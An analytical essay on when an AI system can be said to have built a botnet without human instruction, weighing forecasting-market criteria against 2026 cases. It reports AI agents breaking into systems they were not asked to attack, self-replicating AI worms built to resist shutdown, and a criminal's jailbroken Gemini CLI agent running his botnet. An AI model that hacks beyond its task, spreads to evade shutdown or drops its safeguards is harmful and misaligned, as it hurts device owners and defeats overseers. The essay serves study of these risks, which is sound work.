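# When an AI system counts as having built a botnet without human instruction

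## What a botnet is, and what the question asks

A botnet is a group of computers that an intruder has taken over without their owners' permission and controls together. Each computer is called a bot, and it can be a laptop, server, phone, router or internet-connected household device. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and knock websites offline by flooding them with requests, and some rent theirs out to other criminals. Building or running a botnet is illegal in most jurisdictions.

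The usual definitions of a botnet assume that a person controls it. NIST's *Botnet*, a glossary entry that the US standards agency took from the security company Kaspersky, describes "cyber criminals" who breach machines and organise them into a network that "the criminal can remotely manage". IEEE's *Botnet*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body, calls that person the botmaster or bot herder. In 2026 people began to argue in public about whether an AI system could take the botmaster's place without being told to, and these definitions do little to settle that question.

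### How a botnet comes about

Botnets are generally built in much the same way, though the details vary. An intruder finds a vulnerable machine, typically by using software to probe large numbers of internet addresses. The intruder then gets in through a flaw in the machine's software, a weak password, or a malicious program that the owner runs by mistake. Next, the intruder installs their own program and sets it up to remain on the machine. That program contacts the botnet's command and control, the channel through which the bots receive orders and send back data. The intruder can then use the machine, which, as IEEE points out, still appears to its owner to be working normally.

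Whether a break-in helps build a botnet depends on what the intruder does after getting in. An intruder who breaks into a thousand machines, copies some files and leaves has not built a botnet, because nobody can give those machines orders afterward.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person starting each copy. Many botnets have grown this way, but a worm that wipes each disk it reaches and receives no commands doesn't create a botnet, and a bot herder can collect machines without using a worm. The *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes worms, as is usual, as malware that "autonomously propagates" across many systems. "Autonomously" here means only that the program spreads without a person's help, which requires no intelligence.

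Command and control comes in two main forms. Under central control, every bot contacts one server or a small set of them. In early botnets, the herder posted orders in an internet chat channel, and every bot listening there carried them out. Central control is simple to run, but bots that lose their server can't receive orders, even though they stay infected. Microsoft used this weakness against Waledac, a spam botnet of an estimated 70,000 to 90,000 computers, in February 2010, when it won a court order that temporarily cut off 277 of the domain names the botnet used for command and control.

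Under peer-to-peer control, each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes orders along, so there is no single server to seize. (Waledac could work this way too.) Some peer-to-peer botnets, including Gameover ZeuS, use digital signatures so that bots can tell real orders from forged ones. The bots obey only orders signed with a private key, so whoever holds the key controls the network, even without a central server. An investigator could dismantle such a network, prove that one key had signed every order, and still not know whether a person or a piece of software had used the key.

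### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it the goal. In *Import AI 443*, Jack Clark (2026) describes agents that can "take many actions independently of their human operators", and OpenClaw, software that gives such an agent access to everything on a user's computer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes what he calls powerful AI as a system with a keyboard, a mouse and internet access that can work on a task for hours, days or weeks.

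A traditional worm is a fixed program. It might carry a list of passwords and one or two known software flaws, which it tries in order before moving on to the next address if they all fail. The programmer made every decision in advance, and anyone who reads the code can see what the program will attempt. It would be odd to ask whether a human wanted the break-ins, since a human wrote them into the program. An AI agent that is blocked can instead read the error message, guess at the cause, write new code, pick a different target or give up on the plan. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* says that more freedom to choose tools and actions creates more possible paths between the goal and the outcome. An operator can know the goal and have no idea which path the agent took.

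### Amodei's warning

The botnet warning dates from September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had, he wrote, been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (many agents that work at once and communicate) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

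The botnet claim combines the two. The July swarm did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like it "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He says the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow as AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. Counted from the essay, 6 to 12 months means about March to September 2027.

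Press summaries tend to leave out the claim's conditions. The future swarm must be more capable than the July one but similarly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departs about as far from what its developers intended. Capabilities must also keep rising at the accelerating rate that Amodei describes. The claim is about what a swarm could do, so it would not be refuted if September 2027 passed without any such botnet, or confirmed if an AI system took over a few hundred routers next week.

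Amodei extrapolates from one incident, the July break-in, and supports his forecast by saying that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He gives no number of machines, no test for "taking over" and no calculation linking the break-in to the period of 6 to 12 months. He also does not write that nobody will have instructed the swarm. That idea comes from the comparison with the July agents, which attacked "targets they were not asked to attack".

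Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes security specialists who consider a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched or nearly impossible. One of them, Numa Dhamani of iVerify, thinks it more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally. It seems right to ask that, and to ask the same about the rest of the claim.

### Six parts of the claim

To say that an AI system has built a botnet without human instruction is to make six claims together:

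1. An AI system made the decisions.
2. The access was unauthorised.
3. The system took enough machines.
4. The machines were under common and lasting control.
5. No human instructed the system to do it.
6. The evidence for all this is good enough.

A bet on such an event would need each of these spelled out. Manifold and Metaculus are websites where people forecast events under resolution criteria, the written rules that settle a question yes or no. Neither appears to have published a question on this exact event. Both have questions on related events, such as an AI system copying itself to new machines, and the criteria for a botnet have to be assembled from the criteria for those questions.

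The closest model for judging who makes the decisions is Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which resolved no. A yes required AI software that could write code and run commands, and that actively used these abilities to spread. A program that spread like a simple virus would not have counted. The AI also had to run on every machine in a chain of three. That last requirement is too strict for a botnet, because an AI agent could run on one server and control thousands of routers through an ordinary bot program it had written.

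This also affects the cost. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that traditional botnets hijack devices at little ongoing cost, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power, which he called "a clear leash". That constraint is tight if every bot has to run a model, but probably a good deal looser if one agent controls a conventional botnet.

Whether access is unauthorised depends on whose permission counts. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* sensibly uses the permission of the new hardware's user, whatever the AI's original user may have wanted. A controlled demonstration therefore does not count as a botnet, and neither does a network of honestly rented machines. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit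 that works on the risks of new technologies, imagines an AI system that moves to an outside cloud provider, where its developer can no longer switch it off, and perhaps pays for the service. That would be alarming, but the machines are not bots if the provider has agreed to rent them out.

Gaining unauthorized access may no longer be the hard part of building a botnet. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which concerns systems outside an AI's designated environment, had a median forecast of July 2028 from 14 forecasters. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit the plain wording of that title, and it happened two years before the median date.

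Nobody has fixed a minimum number of machines for a botnet. The Manifold question on malware required a chain of three. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a copy of a Metaculus question on whether an AI system will replicate itself like a computer virus before 2030, requires 50 devices. Traders have at some point put the chance of that at 82%. FritzFrog, a peer-to-peer botnet discovered in 2020, had breached at least 500 servers. Waledac was more than a hundred times that size, and Amodei writes about the entire internet. Evidence for a botnet of 50 machines would barely support his warning, so a claim that an AI system has built a botnet should state the number of machines.

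The neighbouring questions concern copying or access, neither of which amounts to the common and lasting control that a botnet requires. Suppose an AI system copied itself to 50 machines and the copies then had no further contact with one another. The answer to the self-replication question could be yes, but there would be no botnet, because no order could reach all 50. Amodei's word "persistent" suggests that the control must last, though he doesn't say for how long.

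The wording on human instruction varies between questions. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* concerns a system that acts "without direct human intent" to cause a major breach. The background to Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* defines "independently" as without human guidance. A fuller copy of the self-replication question on Manifold excludes a system that needs a deliberate signal from its operator after release to keep spreading. These questions therefore test for different things: intent, guidance and continued control. For example, a person who deliberately releases an AI worm and then walks away has supplied the intent but exercises no control.

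Under all of these wordings, an AI that did most of the work may still have been instructed. Trend Micro, a security company, described a Russian-speaking criminal who used AI to move a live botnet to new command and control in six minutes, doing 11% of the work himself. The AI handled the architecture, coding, deployment and debugging, and it proposed improvements 59 times without being asked. The botnet was still his, because he had told the AI in plain Russian what he wanted.

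For evidence, the self-replication question relies on "credible sources", and the malware question accepts "overwhelming evidence" where nobody has observed the chain directly. A commenter on the malware question, apparently its author, doubted that evidence could ever settle the botnet version, saying it is "pretty much impossible" to tell a botnet owned by an AI from one that a person automates with AI. That may be too pessimistic where an AI company has kept records of what its agents did.

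It is also easy to make the opposite error and blame AI for an ordinary technical failure. After Amodei's essay, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible, but that he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

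An invented case shows how a claim can meet five of the six parts and still fail. A small travel firm tells an agent to collect hotel prices from other companies' websites as cheaply as it can. The websites begin to block the firm's address. Over three weeks, the agent gets into 4,000 home routers, leaves a program on each and sends its requests through them from a control server that it set up itself. An AI made the decisions, the routers' owners did not consent, 4,000 machines is plenty by most standards, one server controlled the routers for weeks, and complete logs survive as evidence. But the logs also show that on the second day the firm's owner typed a message telling the agent to go through other people's routers if it had to. The claim fails because of that instruction. Without it, the firm's only instruction would be to collect prices cheaply. Some people would then say that nobody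 told the agent to build a botnet, and others would say that it was doing its job.

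## The view that spreading without human control is enough

Suppose the travel firm's owner had typed the message about other people's routers before starting the agent, then gone on holiday for three weeks. On one view, that message would hardly matter, because a system acts without human instruction if it can keep spreading without a person's involvement, whoever started it.

The best argument for this view is that once a botnet is spreading without human control, the owners of hijacked devices face the same problem whether the first copy escaped from a test or was released by a criminal. A person who controls a botnet can shut it down, and the police can put pressure on that person. Neither is possible if nobody controls it. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose in 1988, but according to *The rise of Moltbook*, the network was too clogged to carry his removal instructions by the time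 he tried to send them. An AI system could be even harder to stop. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, research published by Anthropic, write that a small model copying itself between household devices would have "no centralized point to shut off". Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe a laboratory worm that runs on a model anyone can download, so no AI company could cut off its service. Fixing one software flaw would not stop it either, because it looks for a different weakness on each machine.

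### The self-replication question, clause by clause

The most detailed rules reflecting this view are those of Metaculus question 31330, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*. Manifold hosts a copy that resolves the same way. For the question to resolve yes, an AI system based on a language model or another large general-purpose model must replicate itself onto 50 or more devices before 1 January 2030. Four clauses define what kind of replication counts.

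The first condition is that replication must not rely on continued human control. A victim can click on a link, and the system can send data back to the person behind it, but after its escape or release it can't depend on a deliberate signal from its operator to go on replicating. A criminal could therefore use the system to collect passwords from 10,000 machines for a year, and the system would still count as having built a botnet without human instruction, provided that it never needed to be told to continue replicating.

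The best case for this view concerns a system that no person can stop, but the word "rely" means the clause also covers a system that simply doesn't need a person. If a criminal builds a secret stop command into an AI worm and never uses it, the worm meets the clause even though its maker could still stop it. To exclude such cases, the rules would have to require that nobody has a working means of stopping the system, which would be much harder to verify.

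The question's second clause reflects this view by counting both accidental and intentional releases, so a company's botched test and a criminal's launch lead to the same answer. Manifold's question about replication against user intent is similarly broad. It covers a virus that a malicious actor designs with a neural network as a component, as well as an AI that escapes to gain computing resources or avoid being turned off.

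Under the third clause, at least one copy must have been "live" and must itself have replicated. Suppose an AI system on one server copies its model weights to 60 machines, each with a different owner, and none of the copies ever runs. The system doesn't count as having built a botnet, even though no person had to help and there are more than 50 copies. One server did all the copying, and unplugging it would end the spread. If one of those copies then starts up and installs a working copy on a 61st machine, the system does count, even if the other 59 stay dormant. This is lenient, because one live copy shows that the system can reproduce from a machine it has reached but doesn't show that 50 copies are working.

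The last clause requires at least 10 of the infected devices to belong to "a different individual or corporation". The fine print gives an example in which one company owns 41 of 50 devices, and the question does not resolve yes because only 9 belong to anyone else. If the company owned 50 of 60 devices, the other 10 would be enough. The clause is there to uphold the words "open internet" in the title, so an AI that has spread only inside one company's network does not count.

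Computers can form a botnet without meeting the ownership clause. For example, 52 hospital computers that an intruder controls together are a botnet, even though they have a single owner. A botnet does require unauthorised access, but the numbered clauses never explicitly say that the owners must not have agreed. An AI system could rent 50 servers from one cloud provider and 10 from another, pay the bills and run live copies of itself on all of them. The phrase "like a computer virus" in the title and the word "infected" in the ownership clause suggest that this should not count, but someone reading the numbered clauses strictly could still count it.

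### The malware chain, and what makes it AI

Manifold's market on AI spreading through malware required a chain of three computers. The AI on the first had to deploy the AI on the second, which had to deploy the AI on the third, each time against the will of the new machine's owner. The first computer could belong to the attacker, so two break-ins would have been enough. In the comments, the market's creator ruled out laboratory demonstrations because they have no real victim.

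Under the market's rules, the AI also had to be in charge of the malware tools and not "propagate like a simple virus". The view needs a condition like this because ordinary worms have spread without human control since at least 1988. If spreading unaided were the whole test, all of them would qualify, and an AI that passed it would not have done anything new.

One commenter asked whether an "if statement", a line of code that makes a program act differently depending on a condition, counts as AI. The author answered that AI in this market meant a large language model. The model had to show some agentic behaviour, roughly the ability to choose its own steps, and not be "just a useless add-on".

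That answer suggests a practical test, which is to remove the model and see whether the worm still spreads. A worm that tries a fixed list of passwords and uses a language model only to write ransom notes would fail, because it would spread just as well without the model. A worm that an AI wrote and a person released would also fail if it contains no model. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* is about using AI to help develop the exploits behind powerful worms, which is a serious but different danger. The worm that Guan and colleagues built passes, because the model works out how to attack each new machine and nothing else in the worm can do that.

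Malware can also depend on a model that doesn't spread it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes Russian malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team discovered in July 2025. The malware used a language model to generate commands in real time for surveying the system and stealing data. The theft would presumably fail without the model, but the Manifold market required the AI to use its abilities to spread, and nothing in the description meets that requirement.

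It is harder to judge a worm that spreads partly through fixed code and partly through an AI model. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, points out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of router and camera. But each new chip architecture required human work, at minimum recompiling the malware. A future worm might use fixed code on familiar devices and a model only on unfamiliar ones. Without the model, it would still spread, but only to familiar devices. It seems fairest to credit the AI only with the machines that the worm could not have reached without the model. If fixed code took 45 of 60 machines, the AI took 15, and it would be misleading to claim that the AI spread to all 60.

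### An AI on the bots, or one directing them from outside

A commenter on the malware market asked about computers that run simple software and query an external AI for directions. The market's author replied that this would not count, because the market was about AI that is harder to shut down because it runs on several independent machines. An AI-controlled botnet would be a different question. A commenter on Manifold's question about user intent drew a similar distinction, saying that a virus that queries a language model in the cloud replicates itself without replicating the model.

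So self-replication and botnet-building are separate achievements. The travel firm's agent took control of 4,000 routers from one server and never copied itself, so neither question would resolve yes because of it, however little its owner had told it. Live copies that never communicate could satisfy the self-replication question without forming a botnet. The view is somewhat harder to use for identifying botnets because the lack of a centre, which makes the spread so hard to stop, also makes common control harder to show. The copies could still be under common control if they passed orders among themselves, as the bots in a peer-to-peer botnet do, and they would then be both a self-replicating AI and a botnet.

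Actual designs often fall between an AI on every bot and an AI on one outside server. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes an "API-based replicator", which steals people's credentials to use a commercial AI provider instead of hosting its own model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers a related possibility with OpenClaw agents. A set of text files of about 50 kilobytes makes each of these agents distinctive. The agent can copy those files to a new server and start a second agent there, while the model stays with its provider.

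The Metaculus rules leave it unclear whether such an agent has replicated "itself". They refer to an AI system based on a model, which the agent is, but their only example of copying involves weights. The case also weakens the inference that nobody can stop an agent that nobody steers. Even with no operator in control, the hosting company could shut down the server, the model provider could block the requests, and a payment company could cut off the agent's money. According to the essay, these options may not last, because an agent can switch to another provider or to an open model, and might run on a distributed system with no ordinary host.

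In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, captured machines with powerful graphics processors run the model, and weaker devices send queries to them. The AI therefore runs on some bots and directs others from outside. If one captured server directs a group of cameras, those cameras are under common control in the ordinary sense, even if no person can reach the server.

A model can also be too big for any one bot. Zhou and Freeman's team divided a single model among 15 cheap TV boxes, none of which could hold it alone. Bailey told Engadget that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer for such a split system, because it does not behave like a worm or virus. Splitting also complicates counting, since one copy spans several devices. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of such boxes, had more than two million devices at its peak, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading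 Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article, reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or roughly one for every 15 devices.

At that ratio, 60 boxes hold four copies. The Metaculus question sets its threshold in devices, so 60 is enough, but under a rule that counted copies, the total would be only four. The 15 boxes in each group have to work together for the model to run, so each group is under common control. If the groups never communicate, they are four botnets of 15 boxes rather than one botnet of 60.

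The model that does the copying may also differ from the model that gets copied. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes another of Anthropic's experiments, in which a very large model ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller one on each target. The large model directed the spread and did not copy itself. Palisade Research, which ran similar laboratory tests, likewise had closed commercial models copy the weights of Qwen, an open model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes prototype malware that brings no model and uses one already on the victim's computer.

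Deciding whether an AI has replicated itself requires settling what "itself" means in each of these cases. That matters much less for deciding whether it has built a botnet, because an AI that takes over machines and keeps them under common control has built one whether it runs on all, some or none of them.

### Whether releasing the system is an instruction

An obvious objection to this view is that a criminal who releases a self-spreading AI has instructed it to spread. *A Mutating AI Powered Virus* (geohot, 2026) describes a hypothetical coffee-shop laptop running a Qwen model under orders to stay alive. The model's prompt describes nearby computers, suggests ways into them, and perhaps includes "some moving prose about a mission to spread". If the model then took control of 4,000 machines, it would have done what its prompt told it to do, even if no human controlled it or gave it further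 instructions after its release.

A defender of the view can reply that an instruction is worth tracking only while someone can change it. The person in the coffee shop didn't choose the 4,000 machines and can't withdraw the prompt, so identifying them does nothing to stop the spread. The prompt may also change. *Personality self-replicators* argues that the files that define these agents will change as the agents copy themselves, and that the versions best at spreading will survive. Someone might release an agent to run cryptocurrency scams and find a year later that its distant descendants are blackmailing hospitals. It would be a stretch to say that this person had given the instruction for a botnet that blackmails hospitals.

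The reply works for the distant descendants but not for the ordinary case, in which the copies do what the first prompt said. There it replaces the question of instruction with one of control. Who released the system also matters more in practice than the reply suggests. It may make no difference to whoever is cleaning up the infected machines, but it matters a great deal for preventing the next outbreak. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that the biggest current threat is malicious people using AI to sharpen their hacking, not AI systems going rogue. If he is right, many of the first self-spreading AI systems will probably be released deliberately. The threat of prison might deter some of those releases, but it would do little to prevent an accidental escape, which calls for better containment at the company running the system.

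The Metaculus rules are therefore a reasonable test of whether an AI system spread without human help, but they don't reliably show whether anyone told it to spread. Anyone using them to identify a botnet built "without human instruction" would have to exclude deliberate releases of systems designed to spread, or at least find out what the first copy was prompted to do.

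## The view that nobody may have asked for the break-ins

On a stricter view, an AI system has not built a botnet without human instruction if anyone told it to break into the machines. If a criminal tells an AI agent to take over routers, the botnet is the criminal's, even if the agent does all the work alone. The agent is then a tool, like the scanning software that bot herders have long used.

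The argument for this view is that a break-in nobody requested shows law-abiding customers what the agent will do with an ordinary job. A requested break-in shows only that the agent can hack and that its safeguards let the request through. If the travel firm's agent hijacked routers because that was a cheap way to collect hotel prices, everyone else who uses the same model has reason to worry, and the company that trained it needs to find the fault.

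Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a report on AI agents that turn to hacking, separates the two dangers in a similar way. An attacker can hijack a company's agent and redirect it, or the agent can act against its owner "without ever being directed to do so". Irregular counts an attacker's orders as direction, along with the designers' orders, so a hijacked agent is still acting on instruction even if its owner knows nothing about it.

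### Three ways of wording the rule

Three forecasting questions express versions of this view, though none is about botnets. The most carefully worded is a Metaculus question, copied in full on Manifold, about whether an AI system will scam someone out of at least $500 before 2030. It requires confirmation that nobody explicitly instructed the system to scam "or engage in other illegal conduct". The rule could be adapted to botnets by replacing scams with break-ins.

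The detailed criteria allow an operator to put a good deal of pressure on the AI. A scam can still count if the operator demanded $1,000 as soon as possible, "WHATEVER IT TAKES", because that demand doesn't directly imply anything illegal. But the scam must be the AI's own idea, and it doesn't count if a human oversaw or evidently intended it. This excludes cases where a criminal words his request carefully. Someone who asks an agent for 4,000 internet connections in strangers' homes, with no questions asked, plainly intends break-ins even if he doesn't mention them.

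The scam question also requires apparent intent by the AI, which logs of its reasoning or a clear pattern of behaviour can establish. An AI that is merely confused doesn't qualify. The same requirement would work well for botnets. An agent might install software on a stranger's server because it mistook the server for one of its owner's test machines. This would be a serious error, but it would not show that the agent was willing to break in.

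The "without human guidance" wording comes from Metaculus question 16014, on independent unauthorised access. The question's background, which Manifold reproduces, mentions a 2018 attack that gave a hacker the data of more than three million TaskRabbit users, and in which an AI supposedly controlled a botnet. The attack is listed there as an example of AI helping a human hacker, and according to the background, no AI had yet done anything similar independently. On this wording, an AI can control a botnet without acting independently.

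The word "guidance" is ambiguous. It could mean only help during the attack, in which case an agent that receives one criminal order and works alone for a month has had none. It could also include any goal, but then no agent could qualify as unguided, since somebody gives every agent a task. The TaskRabbit example suggests a meaning in between, but leaves unclear which instructions count as guidance.

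A third wording comes from a Manifold market that draws on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's description of what AI systems might do with greater access to data and resources. The people deploying or using the AI must not have explicitly instructed it to break into the systems. A break-in still counts if they gave a broad instruction such as "improve our security", but not if they directly ordered the AI to hack a particular laboratory's control system. The market also excludes deliberate attacks in which someone uses the AI as a "dumb tool", for instance by scripting exactly what it should do.

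Those examples leave a wide gap between a broad, lawful goal and an order to attack a named target. An order to attack anything vulnerable falls into the gap. It names no system, but it is hardly innocent. (The market would be of little direct use for most botnets anyway, because it covers only systems that are restricted because misuse could cause serious harm, and a home router is not one of them.)

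### A ladder of instruction

The table lists six kinds of instruction the travel firm's owner could have given the agent, from most to least explicit. For each, it shows whether a botnet of hijacked routers would meet each wording's requirement about human instruction, leaving aside the other conditions.

| What the owner tells the agent | Scam question, adapted to break-ins | "Without human guidance" | MIT-based market |
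|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted attack:** enter these routers, in this way, and install this program | No | No | No |
| **Ordered attack:** take over this provider's routers, by whatever steps work | No | Probably not | No |
| **Standing order:** take over any router you find, and keep going | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| **Pressured goal:** collect hotel prices, never stop, whatever it takes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
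| **Plain goal:** collect hotel prices cheaply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Broken prohibition:** collect the prices, but stay off other people's machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wordings do not differ on how to classify scripted attacks or plain goals. Under all of them, a case can count even if nobody had told the agent not to break in. This is sensible, because a business owner should not have to forbid break-ins in advance. Breaking in despite a ban is still stronger evidence of a fault.

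A pressured goal is harder to judge than it looks in the table, because the meaning of the owner's words depends on what he already knows. Suppose the agent reports that every website has blocked it and that the only remaining way is through other people's routers. The owner replies that he doesn't care and wants the prices by Friday. His reply doesn't mention a break-in and would have been ordinary impatience on the first day, but after that report it amounts to permission. An investigator would need the whole exchange, not just the opening instruction.

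The July attack on Hugging Face falls under assigned goals because the agents were trying to solve a test they had been given, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Much of what security companies described as autonomous hacking in 2026 falls under the higher categories, ordered attacks and standing orders.

### A botnet that an AI ran on orders

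In the best-documented case, the Russian-speaking criminal "bandcampro" used AI to move his botnet to a new server. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (2026) draws on more than 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through a computer's command line, from 19 March to 21 April 2026. The botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic and gave him access to the clinic's patient-management database.

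TrendAI credits the AI with 80% of the design, all of the coding and system commands, and 90% of the diagnosis and debugging. The often-repeated figure of 11% for the man's share is the proportion of the text in the logs that he wrote. This is a crude measure of his share of the work, since a short order can matter more than pages of code.

The six minutes in the report's title are the time between his telling the AI to study the migration plan and the new server running, but no bots had connected to it by then. He took a break, came back, and learned of the problem from the AI. It worked out that traffic was still going to the old server as well and told him to shut that server down. The eight computers did not return to common control until two hours and 40 minutes after he had started.

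The AI made 59 unrequested proposals during the migration, and at another point it suggested putting an idle bot to work. This shows some initiative, but TrendAI compares the man's role to a product manager's, and on the ladder his botnet counts as an attack that a human ordered while leaving the steps to the AI. The scam question's rule against human oversight would exclude the botnet even if the AI had thought of every improvement itself.

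The logs also show that he asked the AI whether it could build a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. The AI refused, although he had already persuaded it to ignore many of its other safeguards. When he could not get around a refusal, he moved on to something else. So in the one 2026 case where an AI demonstrably ran a botnet, the human wanted a larger and more autonomous botnet than the AI would build.

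An investigator who read only one day's logs could still misjudge how much instruction the AI had received. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) explains that the criminal kept some orders in the agent's memory file, which loaded at the start of every session. In it, he wrote that he was an authorised tester and told the AI to save any passwords it found. In a later session, the AI could save a password without a new request from him, and the conversation alone would make this look like the AI's own idea.

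### Agents that chose their own targets

Bandcampro knew whose computers he controlled. Under a standing order, the AI chooses even whose computers to take over, and three other cases from 2026 come close to this arrangement.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a framework that let the model run commands and take orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent searched for servers running one product and found 84. It tried to break in, failed, and judged that the product was not worth more effort. It then compared ten other product families, chose one with about 647,000 installations worldwide, and looked for vulnerable copies in China. It sampled about 100 of some 25,000 candidates and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions,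 but the agent could not get into any of them.

The change of target is notable because a traditional worm could not have decided that its target list was poor. Unit 42 recovered no input from the operator after the initial task. The operator may still have sent some, especially as the agent could take orders by Telegram, but the evidence is consistent with a person who set the direction and then let the agent work alone.

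Unit 42 concludes that the workflow confirms "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That seems too strong, because the agent never broke into a target and so would have had no machines for a botnet. Unit 42 responds that only the settings on particular targets stopped the attacks, and that weaker settings would have let the agent in. This may be right, but the confirmed damage came from separate campaigns that the hacker ran by hand, in which he took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

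The agent's one notable effect on events was to expose its operator. When he sent it a command, it started a file server from his home directory, which gave the researchers access to his tools, target lists and session logs. Nobody had asked for that either, and an unrequested action can be a mistake, which is a good reason to keep the scam question's requirement of apparent intent.

Google's case concerns exploit_agent, an attack system its analysts found on an exposed server. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system connected several language models, studied newly released security fixes to work out what they repaired, then wrote and launched attacks on websites that had not yet installed the fixes. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the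 loop". As recently as September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) had quoted Google as saying it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets.

The November finding is narrower than the phrase suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge only in the following three to six months. The server held stolen data and tools for keeping hidden access to websites and removing other intruders' access. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gives no number of victims and doesn't establish that the system stole the data itself. Human hackers might have taken some or all of it.

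"Without a human in the loop" means that nobody supervised the attack while it ran. A person could still have asked for it, and here somebody clearly did. A comment in the configuration file labelled the language model keys as being for automatic exploitation. Google's announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, describes "bad actors" who use such systems. The victims' data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, which also looks like a person's choice. Exploit_agent therefore passes the control test from the previous view, at least for the stages that Google describes, but fails this view's test because a person asked for the break-ins.

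The orders given to the agent that Symantec captured are on record. Symantec, another security company, had set up a honeypot, a decoy that in this case posed as an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators wanted to use other people's models to run their attacks and leave the owners with the bill, so they sent the decoy their complete instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), the instructions came with about 74 tools, including at least one for controlling a botnet. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the model was to keep finding targets, infecting them and installing software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

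The instructions were a very clear standing order. The operators named no victim and approved no individual attack, but they asked for infections and supplied the means to control the infected machines. The word "rogue" in TechRadar's headline, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, is wrong because an agent that followed these instructions exactly would be obedient.

Symantec's evidence also includes the instruction but no damage, whereas investigators of AI attacks usually find the damage and have to guess at the instruction. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes that the honeypot ran none of the agent's tools, and TechRadar adds that Symantec gives no number of victims. The 127,000 outside requests that the honeypot logged came from tens of thousands of addresses and were mostly other people's probing, so they don't measure the size of a botnet. It is unknown whether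 the agent ever assembled one.

The case raises the question of whose instructions count. If the decoy had been a real company's model, installed to answer customers' questions, the company could truthfully have said that it never asked its AI to attack anyone, even though the thief had. The MIT-based market covers this by referring to the people "deploying or using" the AI, and a rule for botnets should do the same. Otherwise, any stolen model that attacked on a thief's orders would count as acting without human instruction.

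The permission to take 100,000 steps matters less than it may seem to, because allowing an agent to work unsupervised does not make its break-ins any less requested. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who ran an agent on hijacked equipment, pointed it at one French shopping website and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. The agent with 100,000 steps was also allowed to work unsupervised, but it had the whole internet to choose from instead of a named victim.

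### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

The same attack program can fit several rungs of the ladder, depending on who uses it. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, free software for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) explains that ARTEX turns plain-language objectives into commands that AI agents carry out with little human input. It relies on outside models, and attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

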